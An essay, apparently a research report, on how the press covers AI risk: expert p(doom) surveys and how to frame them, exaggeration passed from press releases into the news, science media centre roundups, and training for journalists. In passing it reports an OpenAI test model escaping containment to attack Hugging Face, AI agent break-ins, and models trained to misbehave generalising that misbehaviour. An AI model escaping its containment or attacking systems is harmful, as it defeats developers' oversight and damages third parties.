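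Giving both sides equal room would therefore mislead in a new way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the p(doom) estimates of eleven well-known people, from below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy). A producer could represent both sides by booking those two. But Koehler suspects that people who hear two conflicting experts drift towards the midpoint between them, which here is 50 per cent, ten times the median estimate of researchers in the 2023 survey. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI risk.

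Relying on famous names also introduces bias. Ten of the eleven people on that list put the figure at 10 per cent or more, compared with 38 to 51 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, depending on the question.

Researchers do agree on some other questions, and weight-of-evidence reporting works for those as it does for climate. In 2023, 86 per cent of those asked thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 70 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. They split over the speed of development: 35 per cent said slower progress would make them most optimistic, 27 per cent chose the current pace and 39 per cent chose faster progress. Inkstain's distinction applies here too, because a researcher's estimate of the danger doesn't reveal which policy they favour.

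### What the surveys asked

Journalists cite the 2023 survey most often, but it is now dated. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, offering $50 for a reply. In October 2023, 2,778 people replied, or 15 per cent of the working addresses. Reporters should mention that the funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has paid for much of the work on AI safety.

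Grace and colleagues asked about catastrophe in four ways. Everyone got one general question and one of three more specific versions, assigned at random.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share saying 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome (e.g. human extinction), assuming machines that outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
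| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes the same within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the probability in the third row should be no higher than in the second, yet the median is twice as high. The doubling comes mostly from people's preference for round numbers rather than from the wording of the questions. Hardly anybody answered between 5 and 10 per cent, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 when the share answering 10 or more rises from 47 to 51 per cent. That four-point rise could be due to chance, and a newspaper that reported the doubling would make a small difference look large.

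Wording can matter far more than this. In a separate study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on the form of the question. The low estimates came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that this result is extreme and that nobody has yet repeated it. AI researchers may also handle small probabilities better than most graduates do. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat 5 per cent as a precise figure.

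O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided asking for probabilities. They think forecasting questions hide how uncertain researchers are and how much their views vary, so in the summer of 2024 they asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Malicious use came first, at 11 per cent, then misuse and misinformation. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. In answer to a separate question, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks.

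The team's article for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its own title with "our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because asking for one worry reveals what is at the top of people's minds and very little about what lies second or third. A person can think that extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry most about fraud or fake news, which are already here. The two surveys are compatible, and both put misinformation near the top.

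Response rates are harder to compare than they look. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who began the questionnaire. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed make up about 4 per cent of the 99,516 they invited. They did not pay anyone to take part. A low response rate makes bias possible but does not prove it. A self-selected audience can be very far from typical. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to a question adapted from the 2023 survey was around 50 per cent at a public event on AI risk at Harvard.

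AI Impacts tried harder to limit such bias. Its invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95 per cent of those who began the survey finished it. Researchers who worked in industry or had many citations replied less often than others, though answers varied little by seniority or sector.

Both surveys predate the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and promised the results "soon". Until a newer survey appears, any article about what AI researchers believe relies on answers more than two years old and should give their date.

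Asking a chatbot won't fill the gap. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the second question in the table. The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including the surveys, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist. A reporter who uses a chatbot for background could get that impression.

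### One survey, three headlines

The same question shows how much a reporter's choice of statistic matters. Its 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent, 47 per cent of them were 10 per cent or more, and they ran from zero to 100. Each of these headlines is true of the people who answered:

- Typical AI researcher puts risk of AI destroying or disempowering humanity at 5 per cent
- Nearly half of AI researchers surveyed see at least a one-in-ten risk of AI destroying or disempowering humanity
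- Zero or 100 per cent? AI researchers can't agree on the risk to humanity

Readers who see only the median estimate of 5 per cent may feel reassured, although few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing. Those who see only the share of estimates above 10 per cent may think the profession is frightened. Those who see only the spread may conclude that nobody knows anything and feel free to ignore the subject.

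A reporter could also use a fourth number, the mean, which is 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median. A minority of very high answers raises it. If five people answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 70 per cent, the median is 5 and the mean is about 17, though four of the five gave 10 or less. Kauk calculates that the middle 90 per cent of the real answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent, so enough of them were high to raise the mean in this way.

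A fair sentence about expert estimates has to give the median, show how much experts disagree, and describe the outcome accurately. For example: "Of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey, about half put the chance that AI will one day wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power at 5 per cent or less, and nearly half put it at 10 per cent or more." The next sentence should say that 15 per cent of those invited replied and that these were personal judgements. "Strip it of power" is clumsy but necessary. AI Impacts concedes that "risk of extinction" can mislead as a summary, because many respondents may have had some other catastrophe in mind.

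A single person's p(doom) needs the same care. A reporter needs to find out what event the number refers to, by what date, on what assumptions, and how it compares with other people's answers to the same question. Evan Hubinger's estimate in September 2026 of more than 10 per cent was for the death of every human within ten years. In the survey, 47 per cent of researchers also gave at least 10 per cent, but for a broader event with no deadline. Hubinger's claim is therefore much stronger than theirs, and the survey doesn't show how many of them would agree with it.

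A fair version, short enough to broadcast, might read: "Hubinger thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. That is his own judgement. In 2023 the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe within a century at 5 per cent."

### Is expert opinion worth reporting?

Some researchers think the surveys shouldn't carry this much weight. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". O'Donovan and colleagues object to treating respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. On this view, the surveys measure opinion, and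 reporting it as percentages makes it look like evidence.

Grace and colleagues agree with much of this. They write that the predictions aren't a reliable guide to the truth, and they count the effects of wording as evidence against the predictions' accuracy. AI Impacts defends the survey on narrower grounds. The survey disproved the earlier claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Governments also have to act on guesses about AI, and the guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than those of whoever is in charge.

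AI Impacts argues that worried researchers didn't skew its result, because respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence against bias, but it also means that part of the famous figure comes from people for whom the subject had, in the words of the questionnaire, "come up in conversation a few times", and who answered in a survey that took about 16 minutes.

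Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9 per cent. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), similarly found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Studying the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it, and neither survey can separate the two explanations.

Forecasts can gain some credibility when someone checks them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked a set of predictions about 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly right on tests related to AI research. Three quarters of the forecasters also put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10 per cent. Their record counts against the idea that people worried about AI misjudge the technology in general, though being right about next year's test scores doesn't make them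 right about extinction.

So the objection holds when surveys are used in place of evidence. The 97 per cent figure is persuasive in a climate story because it summarises scientists' research, whereas the 5 per cent figure summarises hunches. Reporters can use the 5 per cent figure to show whether the person they are quoting is typical, but it can't replace evidence about what AI agents did in a particular incident, whether developers could stop them, and which steps between that incident and a catastrophe nobody has demonstrated. A story can include both the survey figure and the evidence if it keeps them separate.

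The other objection is that AI researchers know about AI but not about society. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that will shape the outcome, and the choice of experts changes the answer. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked several groups for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, 3 per cent among AI experts, and 4.75 per cent among specialists in existential risk. The highest median is more than twelve times the lowest, though the groups were small, with only 15 specialists in existential risk.

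The prediction that AI will kill everyone combines several claims, which call for different experts. AI researchers are the right people to ask whether developers can control their systems, biologists whether an uncontrolled system could cause a pandemic, and political scientists whether governments would stop it in time. On lost jobs or biased hiring, economists and lawyers may know more than any of these groups. Researchers who dismiss the danger can also speak outside their expertise. A computer scientist who says that society would simply switch off a dangerous system is speaking outside computer science, and a reporter should ask what that confidence is based on.

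## Can researchers and press offices reduce exaggeration before it reaches the news?

Reporters often learn about new research from a press release written by a university, journal or company. Scientists and press officers can therefore correct an exaggerated claim before any journalist sees it. The best evidence on whether this works comes from health research, where a team at Cardiff University compared journal articles with the press releases and news stories that followed. Only part of this evidence applies to AI, because AI companies and their staff often publish claims without a journal article behind them.

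### From journal article to news story

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article and with the resulting news stories, of which there were 668. They counted any statement stronger than the article's as an exaggeration, such as a claim that wine increases the risk of cancer when the article reported only that wine drinkers had more cancer. They also counted advice that went further than the article's, and claims about people when the article's claims were only about animals or cells.

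Between 33 and 40 per cent of the releases exaggerated, depending on the type of claim. Journalists usually exaggerated when the release did, and mostly didn't when it was careful. Sumner and colleagues mainly blame the scientists, because university press officers generally write releases with them and need their approval to send them out. They also blame competition between universities and the pressure on journalists to write more in less time.

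The comparison can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because press officers and reporters may both be tempted to overstate the same findings. But the pattern mostly held up when Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015.

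| Type of exaggeration | Stories that exaggerated after an exaggerated release, 2011 | After a careful release, 2011 | After an exaggerated release, 2014–15 | After a careful release, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| People inferred from animals or cells | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The result for advice disappeared, probably because exaggerated advice is hard to define. If a press release about chocolate's benefits added a reminder not to eat too much, the coders would have had to count that sensible reminder as an exaggeration because it went beyond the article. The result for causal claims is the most secure. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found the same link with the news for releases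 from prominent journals, though these contained exaggerations less often than the universities' releases.

Press officers may fear that a careful release will get no coverage. Sumner and colleagues found no significant difference in coverage between careful and exaggerated releases from 2011, and neither did Bratton and colleagues in the later sample. But exaggerated releases were covered more often in all six of the two teams' comparisons, by 1 to 12 percentage points, and a Dutch team that Bratton and colleagues cite found that journalists were 1.5 times as likely to pick them up. Exaggeration may therefore slightly increase coverage, but the British samples were too small to detect this.

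Publicity about the problem may have helped. Sumner and colleagues' article came out in December 2014. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), Bratton, Adams and colleagues compared press releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015 and found that the share with an unsupported causal claim had fallen from 28 to 13 per cent. But the 2011 figure was 19 per cent, so 2014 may have been a bad year. Overstatement in the news fell from 30 to 20 per cent, which could be chance.

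The same team calculated that halving the number of overstated press releases would reduce overstated stories only from about 30 to about 22 in every hundred, because reporters overstate about 70 per cent of the findings that releases overstate and about 15 per cent of the others. Press offices can therefore remove some exaggeration, but journalists add some of their own, and some comes from the scientific literature. Bratton and colleagues estimated that 40 per cent of the journal articles based on correlations already claimed a cause.

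### A trial of more careful press releases

To test whether the wording of a release changes the news, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices, which belonged to journals, universities and research funders. The offices sent in their health releases just before publication, 312 in all, and the researchers assigned each one at random to one of four groups:

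- In 64 releases, they suggested changes so that the headline and main claim matched the evidence. A release about an experiment could say that wine "increases" the risk of cancer, but one about a correlation had to use a phrase like "may increase" or "is associated with".
- In 79, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect.
- In 80, they suggested both changes.
- In the remaining 89, the control group, they suggested only a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

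Press officers could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. The researchers then collected 2,257 news items about the studies. Two of the researchers coded each item without knowing which group its press release belonged to.

The main result was a small difference in headlines: 56 per cent matched the evidence among releases assigned to the rewording, compared with 52 per cent among the rest. The main claims in the stories matched in 62 and 60 per cent of cases, a difference that could easily be chance. Where the researchers had suggested a sentence about cause and effect, 15 per cent of stories included such a statement, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere, which could also be chance. The gain in headlines came from the releases assigned both changes, and rewording alone did no better than the control.

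Adams and colleagues also ran an as-treated analysis, which compared the releases as journalists received them, regardless of assigned group. Its results look far better. Headlines matched the evidence in 60 per cent of stories when the release's headline did, and in 32 per cent when it didn't. For main claims the figures were 67 and 39 per cent. A statement about cause and effect appeared in 20 per cent of stories when the release contained one, and in fewer than 1 per cent when it didn't.

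The two analyses differ because the groups ended up with similar releases. Press officers had already begun to write more cautiously, perhaps because they knew about the trial or because careful offices were the ones that joined. They also rejected many of the suggestions, including 59 per cent of those for headlines. Among releases about correlational studies, 76 per cent of headlines were suitably cautious with the rewording and 70 per cent without it, so journalists had little difference to respond to.

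The as-treated analysis gives up the protection of random assignment, because press officers who write cautious releases may work with cautious scientists or be announcing findings that nobody would want to sensationalise. But the numbers are compatible with a real effect. Forty per cent of releases contained a statement about cause and effect when the researchers had suggested one, compared with 17 per cent when they had not. If a fifth of journalists pass such statements on, that 23-point gap would produce a gap of about 5 points in the news, which is what the trial found. This rough calculation doesn't rule out chance, so the trial supports careful wording but doesn't prove that it works.

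The trial gives better evidence that caution does little to reduce news coverage. Journalists covered 55 per cent of the releases assigned to be reworded and 55 per cent of the others. Releases assigned to include a statement about cause and effect got slightly less coverage than the rest (53 against 56 per cent), but those that actually included one got more (66 against 52 per cent). A university therefore has little reason to fear that reporters will ignore an AI result if it announces it carefully.

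### Claims about AI that no press office checks

The Cardiff team used the journal article as its standard, but in AI research the exaggeration may start in the article itself. Savannah Thais of Columbia University argues this in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024). She counts as hype any claim about an AI system's performance or abilities that lacks support from sound experiments or theory. For example, developers may report that a system understands language because it did well on a multiple-choice test. Others test a system in the laboratory and sell it for use in very different settings. Thais describes a tool from the company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An audit by outside researchers found that it missed most cases.

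She asks researchers to describe systems in exact terms, report how uncertain their results are, and prove that a system works before anyone deploys it. She wants them to rely less on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) and to treat experts in other fields as equals. She says public funders should support research that industry neglects, such as when predictions are reliable. She wants regulators to require independent audits, make developers of public-sector systems disclose their data and methods, and use existing laws on consumer protection, product liability and fraud. She also wants reporters to learn enough about the technology to avoid repeating the hype.

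Precise language may not always be modest. DeepMind's Go-playing system played better than any person, so its researchers' word "superhuman", which Thais objects to, was accurate for that game. Her standard of precision should also apply to claims about what AI can't do. Some of her examples of AI's weaknesses come from systems that companies have since replaced, so a reporter would need newer tests before repeating them today.

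Thais's proposals for researchers depend on people such as journal editors, who can reject a paper, and funders, who can withhold a grant. A company can announce its own model without a journal or a grant. Independent audits could constrain companies if governments required them, because auditors can check claims about performance. Consumer protection and fraud law also apply to companies, but they mainly cover what companies tell customers and investors, so they would do little about a boast about a model that isn't for sale.

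OpenAI made such an announcement in July 2026, when it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Most national media kept the framing of OpenAI's press release, according to *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, an article on the Straight Arrow news site. That framing presented the company's models as dangerously powerful and the company as a responsible steward. The incident was real, so the announcement was not simply hype. An auditor could have checked the claims about the model's abilities, but neither an auditor nor a regulator can tell a newsroom which part of a true story to lead with.

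Posts by staff are even harder to control. When Jacob Coxon posted his warning on X, he wasn't selling a product or announcing research, so only one of Thais's measures would have applied to him, the general duty of researchers to support what they say. Companies could restrict what employees post, but that would silence well-supported warnings along with unsupported ones, and companies would have an interest in silencing both. For posts like his, a quick response from other experts is more practical than a check beforehand.

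### How a science media centre handles a breaking story

A science media centre collects comments from researchers and sends them to journalists while a story is breaking. The first opened in London in 2002, after a parliamentary committee called for more expert information when science was under attack in the headlines, as it had been over genetically modified crops. It is a charity and has inspired similar centres in Germany, Australia, New Zealand and elsewhere.

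When deciding whether to act, the Science Media Centre's London staff concentrate on the biggest science stories of the day, messy or politicised subjects, and new studies that reporters might sensationalise, according to its *FAQs from journalists* (2016). To find experts, the Centre keeps a database of more than 3,000, according to its guidance for scientists, and it asks them to give media work priority because most stories are big for only a day. It chooses people who work for respected institutions, publish in peer-reviewed journals and are willing to talk to reporters, and it doesn't choose them for their opinions.

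Staff at the Science Media Centre ask each expert for a written comment or an interview, and for a voluntary declaration of any interest, paid or unpaid, that a reasonable outsider might see as a conflict. In what it calls a rapid reaction, the centre emails comments and any declarations to reporters on its list as they arrive, sometimes several times in a day, and then puts everything on its website. It can start work before a new study is published because journalists on the list agree not to publish before a set time. According to a note to the centre's *expert reaction to high numbers of flu hospitalisations*, this gives scientists time to respond before the research is announced.

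One such roundup covered a study of AI in medicine published in *Science* on 30 April 2026. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey called the first sentence of the press release "too optimistic". According to that sentence, the AI outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions, but it had only suggested diagnoses from written records. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield added that the emergency data covered 76 patients at one elite hospital. The AI correctly diagnosed 67 per cent of them at triage, against 55 and 50 per cent for two doctors, but nobody had analysed which patients it got wrong. A reporter with no medical training could have used both experts' points before the story ran.

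The Science Media Centre also published comments from six people on the OpenAI incident, in *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, said that the AI had not gone rogue in the science-fiction sense but that developers needed much stronger assumptions about containment. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London thought the real story was OpenAI's failure to contain its own test. He added that the company's warning about its model's "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" also served as an advertisement. Daniel Card of BCS, the British professional body for computing, cautioned that OpenAI had released too little technical detail for firm conclusions.

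These comments would have helped a reporter question OpenAI's framing, and they neither dismissed the risks nor predicted disaster. But the centre introduced none of the six commenters as a specialist in AI safety, and one was a clinical lecturer at Oxford. Comments meant to correct hype can also contain it. Another commenter, from Oxford's business school, wrote mostly about productivity and claimed without evidence that AI agents can build in five minutes a website that once took two months and £80,000.

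The German centre, which opened in 2015, employs an editor for digital affairs and technology, Samantha Hofmann. She chaired the briefing recorded in Science Media Center Germany's *Einfluss künstlicher Intelligenz auf den Forschungsprozess* (2025), in which a drug researcher, a machine learning specialist and a philosopher of science discussed how AI is changing research. On 25 August 2026, two weeks before Coxon's thread, she chaired another on the future of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The panel in Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026) included Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group in Tübingen on making AI systems safe and efficient, so reporters who attended could have met a safety researcher before they urgently needed one. Science Media Centre New Zealand's *Large Language Models (LLMs)* lists reactions that the centre collected in January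 2026 to a finding that chatbots trained to behave badly at one task may misbehave at others.

Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of news coverage with and without a science media centre's comments. The Science Media Centre tells its experts that it has had "tremendous success" in getting scientists' views into the national media, but a quotation in a story doesn't show that the story was more accurate. The Cardiff studies make it plausible that comments affect coverage, since journalists under pressure often use the wording they receive. However, the studies don't show what happens when a reporter receives both an exciting press release and cautious comments.

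The centres are also slow compared with X. The Next Web had reported Coxon's warning by 08:33 London time, and the London centre's published hours begin at 9 am on weekdays. The centre gives priority to national news reporters and says it lacks the resources to help most trade journalists and bloggers. It could still have helped the daily newspapers, but the first accounts would have reached readers without its input.

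### Bias, interests and ready-made quotations

*Nature* reported in 2013 that the biggest complaint about the London centre was that it behaved more like a public relations agency than a source of accurate information. The centre openly says that it exists to represent mainstream science. It replies that staff choose experts for their knowledge, put forward people who disagree when scientists are divided, and don't seek out a dissenter just for balance. That last rule protects reporters from false balance on subjects such as climate change.

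On AI risk, the rule creates a problem that the Science Media Centre's general defence doesn't address. Experts are divided, and if staff rely on whoever replies first, the comments may not reflect the range of opinion. Scientists are also not clearly separate from the industry. Thais notes that many leading academic AI researchers receive money from technology companies. On its *for scientists* page, the centre describes strong connections with industry and says it holds off-the-record meetings on how scientists should communicate about controversial subjects. These meetings may produce clearer explanations, but outsiders can't tell whether they also produce an agreed position.

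Conflicts of interest have caused the centre more concrete trouble. In 2023 it held a panel that played down the risks of ultra-processed food, and the *Guardian* reported that three of the five scientists had links to the manufacturers. The centre had given the scientists' declarations to journalists, who left them out of their stories. Readers may therefore not learn about interests that have been disclosed to reporters. In the OpenAI roundup, three of the six contributors didn't reply to the request for declarations, and the centre published their comments with a note that they hadn't replied.

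Disclosure worked better in the roundup on AI in medicine, at least in informing reporters. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London argued that Britain and Europe needed their own medical AI, trained on their own patients, and named Nightingale AI as the answer. He declared that he leads Nightingale AI, so a reporter could decide whether to quote his criticism of American models and leave out his promotion of it.

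The London centre limits each donor's contribution to 5 per cent of the centre's annual income, with exceptions for a few large charitable trusts such as Wellcome, and says that funders get nothing in return. The limit prevents one company from buying influence but does less to stop many donors with a shared interest from influencing the centre.

Other critics worry that ready-made quotations make reporters passive. This is plausible, because the Cardiff results show how closely journalists follow the text they receive. Newspapers that use the same comments may also offer readers less variety than they appear to. But without those comments, a reporter with an hour to write might have only the company's press release. The centre says it still expects journalists who interview its experts to check for conflicts of interest themselves.

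### Does communication training for scientists help?

Scientists who comment on the news may need to explain a probability or a technical incident in a few sentences. Universities increasingly offer training for this, and usually evaluate it by asking trainees whether it helped. *Assessment by Audiences Shows Little Effect of Science Communication Training* (Rubega, Burgio and colleagues, 2021) instead evaluated training by asking audiences.

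Rubega and colleagues taught a semester-long course at the University of Connecticut in three successive years to 29 early-career researchers in science and engineering, nearly all of them graduate students. The trainees studied common barriers to communication, gave two recorded interviews each to journalism students, and saw from the resulting news stories what they had failed to get across. The researchers paired each trainee with an untrained student of the same sex and first language and, as far as possible, from the same field. Before and after the course, both members of each pair recorded an answer of up to three minutes to the question "How does the scientific process work?" Undergraduates each watched one video and rated it from 1 to 7 on 16 points, such as whether the presentation was clear and the speaker seemed knowledgeable.

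Trainees improved by only a fifth to a quarter of a point. The untrained students improved almost as much, perhaps because they had matured or had answered the question before, and the difference between the groups was too small to credit to the course. Trainees gave their own ability to engage the public a median rating of 5.37, while the undergraduates in their audience gave them 3.40. A university that relies on trainees' self-ratings could therefore conclude that a course works when audiences see no improvement.

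The study was small, and the trainees had chosen to take the course, so random assignment might have given a different result. The trainees also had to answer a general question rather than talk about their own research. The undergraduates disagreed widely about the same video, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect. Rubega said in UConn Today's *Testing the Success of Their Communication Class, Scientists are Surprised* that the students had learned a lot about the pitfalls of communication, but that knowing about them was not the same as being able to communicate. The article also notes that a workshop of a couple of hours or a day is unlikely to do better on its own.

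Rubega and colleagues tested whether audiences found the speakers clear, engaging and credible. They did not test whether the speakers were accurate or whether viewers understood the subject afterwards. For AI risk, accuracy matters at least as much as polish. A scientist could get the highest score on all 16 points while stating a p(doom) without saying which catastrophe it refers to or by what date.

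## Does training journalists change what they publish?

Journalists can exaggerate a finding even when the press release is careful, so reformers also try to train journalists. In a test, German reporters who watched a seven-minute video wrote accurate headlines far more often than reporters who didn't. But researchers who followed trainees back to work have mostly found small changes in their stories, and they have rarely compared those stories with an untrained group's. The organisations that teach AI reporting have mainly published how many people they taught and what those people thought of the course.

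### What the AI programmes teach

The Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that funds journalism, began its AI Spotlight Series in April 2024. Karen Hao, the journalist and critic of AI hype, led the design. The Pulitzer Center's *Reflections on the Inaugural AI Spotlight Series* (2025) describes three courses:

- "Introduction to Reporting on AI" lasts 90 minutes and is open to anyone who registers. It covers the history of AI and its technical terms, for reporters who know little or nothing about the subject.
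- "An Editor's Guide to AI" teaches editors what kinds of AI story they will come across and how to avoid hype. Editors have to apply.
- "Reporting on AI Intensive" gives experienced technology reporters six hours of teaching over three days, with reading and assignments in between. They also have to apply.

In Andrew Deck's *Pulitzer’s AI Spotlight Series will train 1,000 journalists on AI accountability reporting* (Nieman Lab, 2024), Hao said the introduction was for people like a health reporter whose local hospital is adopting AI. Marina Walker Guevara, the Center's executive editor, wanted to reach editors because they had often turned down AI stories with replies like "This sounds fascinating but we don't cover tech".

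Kao's *Now Available on Demand* (2025) reports that the Pulitzer Center had trained nearly 3,000 journalists and editors in seven languages by November 2025, and announces a free online version of the curriculum. By then the Center had also chosen eight journalists from countries including India, Peru and Zimbabwe as local trainers. The Center's *Building a Global Community of AI Accountability Reporters* (2026) reports that these trainers had run 12 sessions for at least 130 people by February 2026. Homayoon Sarwari, an Afghan journalist teaching in Kyrgyzstan, used the material to discuss surveillance in Afghanistan and how AI systems affect Afghan asylum seekers.

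The Tarbell Fellowship lasts a year and consists of ten weeks of training, a week-long summit in the San Francisco Bay Area and a nine-month placement in a newsroom (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*). Earlier hosts include the *Guardian*, Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News. Fellows receive $60,000 to $80,000, or up to $110,000 if they have at least five years' experience in journalism or AI. Some critics object to the Center's funding, which is a separate question from whether the training works.

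The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit* is a website rather than a course. It grew out of a 2023 workshop at the University of Cambridge, where participants thought that journalists already had lists of principles and needed a single place to find help. It includes ethical guidelines, a database of experts, introductions to AI research that correct common myths, and a list of organisations that offer technology journalists grants or free legal advice. The toolkit is for press officers and researchers as well as reporters, and the Cambridge team last updated it in January 2025.

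These programmes start from different ideas of what is wrong with the coverage. The Cambridge team wants to challenge "industry-driven narratives" and offers Hao's series on "AI colonialism" as a model. Hao and Walker Guevara both attended the workshop. The Tarbell Center looks for people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", and tells them that journalists can lead the public debate and draw attention to particular policy proposals. Either approach could change what reporters cover without making them more accurate. A reporter who switches from extinction to data centres' water use could distort either subject.

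Trainers can also be wrong about the fault they are correcting. In 2024, Fermiano and Goerg interviewed 12 specialists on AI and society on behalf of the Pulitzer Center for *From Hype to Reality*. A few complained that journalists put existential risk ahead of immediate problems such as biased algorithms. But Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in only a small share of articles published about AI's harms in that period. A course based on that complaint would have taught reporters to avoid something most of them weren't doing.

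### What the programmes count

By January 2025 the Pulitzer Center had trained more than 1,600 people, of whom 290, fewer than one in five, had given feedback. Of the 278 who answered a survey after the introductory course, 96 per cent found the course beneficial and 88 per cent agreed that it had improved their ability to report on AI. People who liked the course may have been more likely to reply. Even if everyone had replied, self-ratings would be weak evidence, as Rubega and colleagues found with scientists.

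Even the Pulitzer Center's simple totals need checking. In January 2025 it counted trainees from 122 countries. Its annual report for that year (Pulitzer Center, 2026) gave 114, although the number of trainees had nearly doubled by then.

The best evidence that the series changed any journalism is one story. Indulekha Aravind, a features writer in India, attended an introductory session and then investigated how much water data centres use in Indian cities where water is scarce. She told the Center that she "definitely would not have taken up this issue" without the session. One testimonial can't show how often this happens, but it is more informative than a satisfaction score because Aravind says what she would otherwise have done.

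The Center also reports reforms that followed its journalists' stories. Sofia Schurig investigated the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material for the Brazilian outlet Núcleo, and Meta removed 14 Instagram accounts that she found distributing illegal material. Kao adds that Brazilian officials later took down a foreign website and publicly cited Núcleo's report as their basis. This is strong evidence that investigative reporting can lead to reform. But Schurig held a fellowship from the Center and spent ten months on the investigation, so her success doesn't show what a 90-minute webinar can do.

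To find out whether a course changes journalism, an evaluator could compare the stories that trainees published before and after it with stories that similar untrained journalists published over the same months. Coders would score all the stories without knowing who wrote them or when, because an evaluator who hopes for improvement may see it in an ambiguous sentence. The untrained group is needed because news events also change coverage. A reporter who took a course in August 2026 would probably have written more about extinction in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, whatever the course had taught.

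The programme accounts from the Pulitzer Center, the Tarbell Center and the Cambridge team don't mention any comparison of work published by trained and untrained journalists. In a chapter on measuring impact, Fermiano and Goerg propose testing trainees' knowledge before and after a course, measuring how varied the sources in AI stories are, and judging how deep the investigations go, but they don't propose an untrained comparison group. The specialists they interviewed most often mentioned a rise in nuanced stories, changes in policy and public outcry as signs of success. Public outcry is a poor measure of accuracy, because a false alarm can cause it as easily as a sound investigation.

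The Pulitzer Center could run a fair test without much difficulty. It limits its intensive course to 25 or 30 people, so if enough suitable reporters apply, it could choose among them by lottery and compare the stories of those admitted with the stories of those turned away.

### A seven-minute lesson

The strongest evidence for training comes from science reporting. *Improving science literacy in the newsroom* (Berger, Kerkhof and Noske, 2026) reports an experiment with 260 German journalists. Half watched a video that explained five things to check in any study: who paid for it, who took part, what the statistics mean, whether it can show cause and effect, and whether the charts mislead. All the journalists then wrote headlines for stories about scientific studies. The researchers had picked studies that people are especially likely to misinterpret, according to *Improving scientific accuracy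 in journalism*, a press release from PNAS Nexus, the journal that published the trial.

Journalists who had watched the video got 64 per cent of headlines right, compared with 36 per cent in the control group. That is a very large effect for seven minutes of training, and far larger than the one Adams and colleagues found from more careful press releases.

However, Adams and colleagues examined published news, while the German journalists were doing an exercise for researchers, with no editor to satisfy and no competing outlet to beat. In many newsrooms, someone other than the reporter also writes the headline. Even in the exercise, those who watched the video got more than a third of their headlines wrong.

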